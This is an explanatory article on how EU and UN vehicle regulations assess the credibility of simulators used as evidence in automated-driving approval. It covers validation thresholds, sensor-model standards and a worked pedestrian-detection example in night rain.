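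The handbook records the data pedigree, meaning the real measurements the simulator is based on and their quality. If engineers fitted the virtual camera's noise to daytime recordings, the pedigree should show that before anyone relies on the night scenes.

Sensitivity analysis shows which settings matter most. Engineers change each one slightly and see how the results change. If halving the number of raindrops hardly affects how many pedestrians the detector misses, but slightly dimmer headlights double the misses, the engineers need to measure the headlights carefully.

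For validation, the manufacturer compares simulated results with real ones. The regulation suggests metrics such as the detection rate, positions and speeds over time, and the moment braking begins. The manufacturer then estimates the uncertainty from the inputs, settings and modelling assumptions, and calculates how far this uncertainty could shift the result. Depending on the size of that shift, the manufacturer has to add a safety margin.

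The assessment defines the "envelope" within which the manufacturer may use the simulator, rather than certifying it for general use. The envelope might include lane keeping by day but not pedestrian detection at night.

### What the manufacturer decides

Part 4 leaves the manufacturer to decide how closely simulated and real results must agree. The manufacturer sets this correlation threshold, justifies it for the purpose of the test, and then shows that the simulator meets it.

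Suppose a detector finds 188 of 200 real pedestrians (94%) and 196 of their simulated copies (98%). A manufacturer that allows a difference of five percentage points can report that the simulator passed, but one that allows only two must report that it failed. The detector missed 12 real pedestrians and only 4 simulated ones, though a five-point threshold may still look reasonable. The authority can reject the manufacturer's justification for such a threshold, but the regulation doesn't set a limit that it could cite.

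The manufacturer also chooses which parts of the simulator to validate. It can test individual models, such as the camera model, the sensor together with the simulated surroundings, the vehicle together with its surroundings, or everything at once. The regulation requires only "one or more" of these, so a manufacturer might never compare its virtual camera directly with the real one.

Testing everything together is closest to how the manufacturer will use the simulator, but errors can cancel out. For example, if the simulated rain is too faint and the virtual camera is too noisy, the detection rate can still be correct. In heavier rain, the two errors may no longer cancel out.

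*Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024), a non-binding guide from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, recommends that manufacturers validate both the parts of a simulator and the whole. It argues that this earns the simulator the most trust, because testers will use it in conditions beyond those of the validation. It also advises against validating a simulator on the scenarios used to calibrate it.

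For cameras, the guide suggests photographing standard charts to measure colour, sharpness and the response to brightness. Engineers then check the virtual camera in a simulated scene. In the guide's example, they compare the contrast between a lane marking and the road, in conditions ranging from ideal to the worst the system must handle. Finally, they run the lane detector on real and simulated data from the same place. The same method would work for a pedestrian's coat against wet asphalt. However, the guide's list of camera effects leaves out rolling shutters and the merging of exposures. It also describes noise as added white noise, although real noise varies with brightness.

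The guide also includes scoring schemes, one of which NASA developed after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. It scores simulators from 0 to 4, and a simulator gets a 4 for validation only if all its outputs agree with the real system across the full range of operation. The guide does not specify which level a driving simulator needs, so the manufacturer has to justify a target and agree on it with the authority.

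Another scheme, with levels from 0 to 3, gives the lowest level to models that are "either unknown or fully empirical", because a model that only fits measurements may not work outside their range. A network that learned the appearance of rain from recordings seems to fit that description. A physics-based renderer would therefore start with an advantage over a world model, even if the world model's images were closer to the real camera's.

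### Certified software and accurate images

A vendor may offer a certificate that its simulator is qualified as a software tool under ISO 26262. The EU assessment draws on that standard to set the level of scrutiny for each model or tool, but the certificate covers less than the authority has to judge.

Under ISO 26262, a tool's confidence level depends on whether an error in the tool could introduce a fault into the car's software or hide one, and on how likely developers are to notice. Of the three levels, only levels 2 and 3 require the tool to be qualified, and the method depends on the integrity level (ASIL) of the software.

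Suppose a simulator's specification requires the virtual camera to add random noise with a standard deviation of 2 brightness levels to every pixel. The simulator does that, passes all its software tests and receives its certificate. The carmaker's real camera amplifies dark signals, so its noise at night is 8 levels. A pedestrian's coat is 6 levels brighter than the road behind it. That difference is three times the noise in the simulated image but less than the noise in the real one.

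The certificate is correct because the software contains no error, but the specification describes a different camera from the carmaker's. A comparison with recordings from the carmaker's camera would reveal the mismatch, whereas further software tests would not. The EU text distinguishes verification, which establishes that the simulator implements its design correctly, from validation, which establishes that the design represents the real world well enough for its intended use.

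A claim of realism can be just as incomplete. Suppose a vendor advertises its night footage as "indistinguishable" from real footage because viewers cannot tell them apart. Viewers' opinions provide none of the information the EU text would require from the manufacturer: the measurements behind the virtual camera, the settings that most affect the results, how closely real and simulated results agree, and the remaining uncertainty.

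Some vendors are more careful. *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*, an article by London, an engineer at the simulator company rFpro, acknowledges that every simulation engine has limitations. rFpro published it by the end of May this year, before the UN vote. For each element of its simulator, rFpro documents the tests it ran, the range in which the results hold and the known limits. It checked its lighting and fog against theory, and a generic camera model against both theory and experiments. A carmaker would still have to show that the generic model, with suitable settings, matches its own camera. The EU regulation also requires manufacturers to explain why they trust products from outside suppliers.

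### The 2026 amendment and the UN regulations

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended the EU rules in March 2026 but left Part 4 unchanged. In Annex III, it replaced a diagram of distances at junctions and a paragraph on suppliers. It also added an annex on automated valet parking, under which the approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria for physical tests. These tests include objects that are hard for the sensors to detect, such as ones with little contrast to the background. The manufacturer still sets the threshold for any simulator it uses.

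For driver assistance, UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) contains almost the same credibility framework. (UNECE is the UN commission that hosts WP.29.) The main difference is that the original version of R171 mostly uses "should" or "it is recommended" where the EU text uses "shall" for the manufacturer's duties.

R171 is more specific about disagreements. If virtual tests do not reproduce the physical results well enough, the assessor may ask for either or both to be repeated, and the manufacturer has to explain the difference. Its metrics also compare the assistance system's performance in virtual and real tests, whereas the EU text compares the simulation itself with the real world. An assessor using R171's metrics can therefore more easily overlook a virtual camera that produces inaccurate images if the system still behaves as it does in the real test.

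R185, the regulation for fully automated driving, shares its technical rules with the global technical regulation. According to London, the draft global regulation requires manufacturers to describe each simulator's scope, limitations, assumptions and sources of uncertainty. They must also estimate numerical errors and explain any differences between simulated and real results. The draft sets no level of fidelity, but the quality of the simulation should be proportionate to the risk. London interprets the rules as making simulation compulsory, but this interpretation comes from a company that sells simulators and would benefit from such a requirement.

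More detail should come from a guidance document that UN working groups are still drafting. The May 2026 version, UNECE's *ADS* (2026), covers frameworks for simulation credibility and adds no new obligations. WP.29 may adopt a revised version in March 2027, according to UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026). That is about two months after R185 is due to enter into force, so the first applicants may have to work from a draft.

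### Standards for simulators and sensor models

In October 2026, ISO published ISO/PAS 34506, a specification for virtual test environments. It qualifies an environment by its performance, its development process and how testers use it. This is broader than tool qualification under ISO 26262, which focuses on software errors. But ISO/PAS 34506 excludes the validation of individual sensor models, so a manufacturer could follow it and still not know whether its virtual camera resembles the real one.

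Two other documents partly fill this gap. ISO 11010-2 classifies perception sensor models, which helps a carmaker and its supplier agree on the type of model they need. For instance, a carmaker could ask for a model that produces raw images and not just a list of objects. The standard sets no accuracy limits, so two models in the same class may differ greatly in how well they match a given sensor.

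In January 2026 the British industry association TechWorks published guidelines for a sensor-model handbook. Such a handbook documents one sensor model, as the EU's simulation handbook documents the whole simulator. The authority can use it to see how the supplier tested the model and where the model stops being reliable. The carmaker still has to decide whether the model is accurate enough for its own detector.

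### One claim, step by step

Suppose a manufacturer tells the authority that its camera detects pedestrians at night in rain, and cites 50,000 simulated scenes as evidence. The detector missed 500 pedestrians, or 1%, and the safety case allows 2%. The table shows how the authority would judge this claim in the EU assessment.

| Step | What the authority would ask | What current methods can answer |
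|---|---|---|
| Scope | Which camera, speeds, rain rates and street lighting do the scenes include? Did the detector process images in all of them? | All of it, from the simulator's settings and test records |
| Criticality | What happens if the claim is wrong, and how much of the evidence is simulated? | The possible harm and the share of simulated tests, but not the probability that the claim is wrong |
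| Data pedigree | Which recordings determined the rain, the headlights and the camera noise? | Most of it, if the manufacturer made recordings with its own camera on wet nights |
| Verification | Does the software follow its design, and can the team repeat a run exactly? | Most of it, through ordinary software testing |
| Sensitivity | Which settings change the number of missed pedestrians most? | The effect of every setting the simulator has, but not of anything it leaves out |
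| Validation | Does the detector miss the same pedestrians in real and simulated rain? | Only as much as matched recordings from rainy nights allow |
| Uncertainty | How far could the real miss rate be from 1%, and what margin covers the difference? | The effect of known uncertainties, but not of missing physics |
| Authority's own tests | Does the car stop for a dummy on a dark, wet track? | Yes or no for a few staged scenes, but not a miss rate |

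Running 50,000 scenes reduces only the random error in the simulated miss rate. If the scenes are independent, random variation leaves that rate between about 0.9% and 1.1%. Suppose the engineers then vary the rain and camera noise within the range that their measurements allow, and the miss rate moves between 0.6% and 2.4%. That range is about ten times as wide, and running more scenes won't narrow it, though better measurements of rain and noise might.

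The upper end of the range exceeds the permitted 2%, so the claim fails once the manufacturer accounts for this uncertainty. If the settings can add 1.4 percentage points to the result, the simulated miss rate must be no higher than 0.6%. The manufacturer can improve the detector, reduce the uncertainty or limit the claim to lighter rain.

This calculation leaves out anything the simulator cannot vary, which may include spray from other vehicles. Matched real recordings can fill that gap if spray occurs in them as often as on the road. If 300 independent pairs from rainy nights showed no case of false confidence, the bound derived earlier would add about one percentage point to the simulated miss rate. That would put the upper limit at about 2%, leaving no margin.

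In their guide, Ciuffo and colleagues distinguish simulation that replaces all physical tests from simulation that gets "partial credit", meaning it replaces only some of them. Partial credit seems the most this manufacturer could reasonably expect. The authority might accept simulated scenes for the rain rates and lighting in the matched recordings, but require more physical tests for heavy rain.

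### Should the threshold be flexible?

Ciuffo and colleagues defend the lack of fixed thresholds by arguing that simulators differ too much in design and purpose for one set of metrics and limits to suit them all. A difference of two percentage points in detection rate might not matter when a developer is searching for failures, but it would be far too large for a claim that the detector misses one pedestrian in a thousand. London makes a similar point from the vendor's side, adding that accuracy depends on how users configure the simulator, which makes products hard to compare.

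Flexibility also creates problems for manufacturers. Foretellix's *A Unified Approach to Simulation Trustworthiness in AV Development* reports that carmakers struggle to justify simulated evidence to regulators because engineers lack shared terms and metrics. Foretellix sells a method for solving this problem, but the difficulty is plausible because a carmaker can't know in advance whether an authority will accept its threshold. An expert quoted by Autonomous Vehicle International says that existing simulation frameworks already have trouble covering driver assistance, which is much simpler than automated driving.

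Authorities and technical services, the test organisations that assess vehicles for them, need considerable expertise to judge a threshold that someone else has chosen. Talks on allowing virtual tests as an alternative to physical ones in other UN regulations have raised the question of what expertise is needed. UNECE's *Introduction of Virtual Testing* (2026) reports that participants in a May workshop, including carmakers' and suppliers' associations, still had to agree on credibility levels, safety margins and the skills that auditors need. At a further workshop, according to GlobalAutoRegs, the United Kingdom and the European Commission presented a proposal based on R185, and the carmakers' association OICA presented a "multi-layer approach". Credibility levels, safety margins and the qualifications required of authorities and technical services were still unresolved.

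A flexible threshold can become meaningless. For example, most of the Warwick group's calibration pairs would meet its pass mark even with a poor simulator. A manufacturer could also make its threshold meaningless by choosing it after seeing the results. Under the EU text, the manufacturer chooses the threshold in the analysis stage, before validation. An authority could enforce this by asking for the threshold before the manufacturer runs the comparison.

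A single numerical limit for all simulators would probably be a mistake, but manufacturers could report their results much more uniformly. For any claim about perception, an authority could require them to report the number of matched real scenes, the recording conditions, and the number of scenes that passed in simulation but failed in reality. ASAM's working group on standard measures of simulation quality could help. Without common reporting, two authorities could read the same handbook and reach different decisions, and under R185 the more lenient decision would also count in the stricter authority's country.
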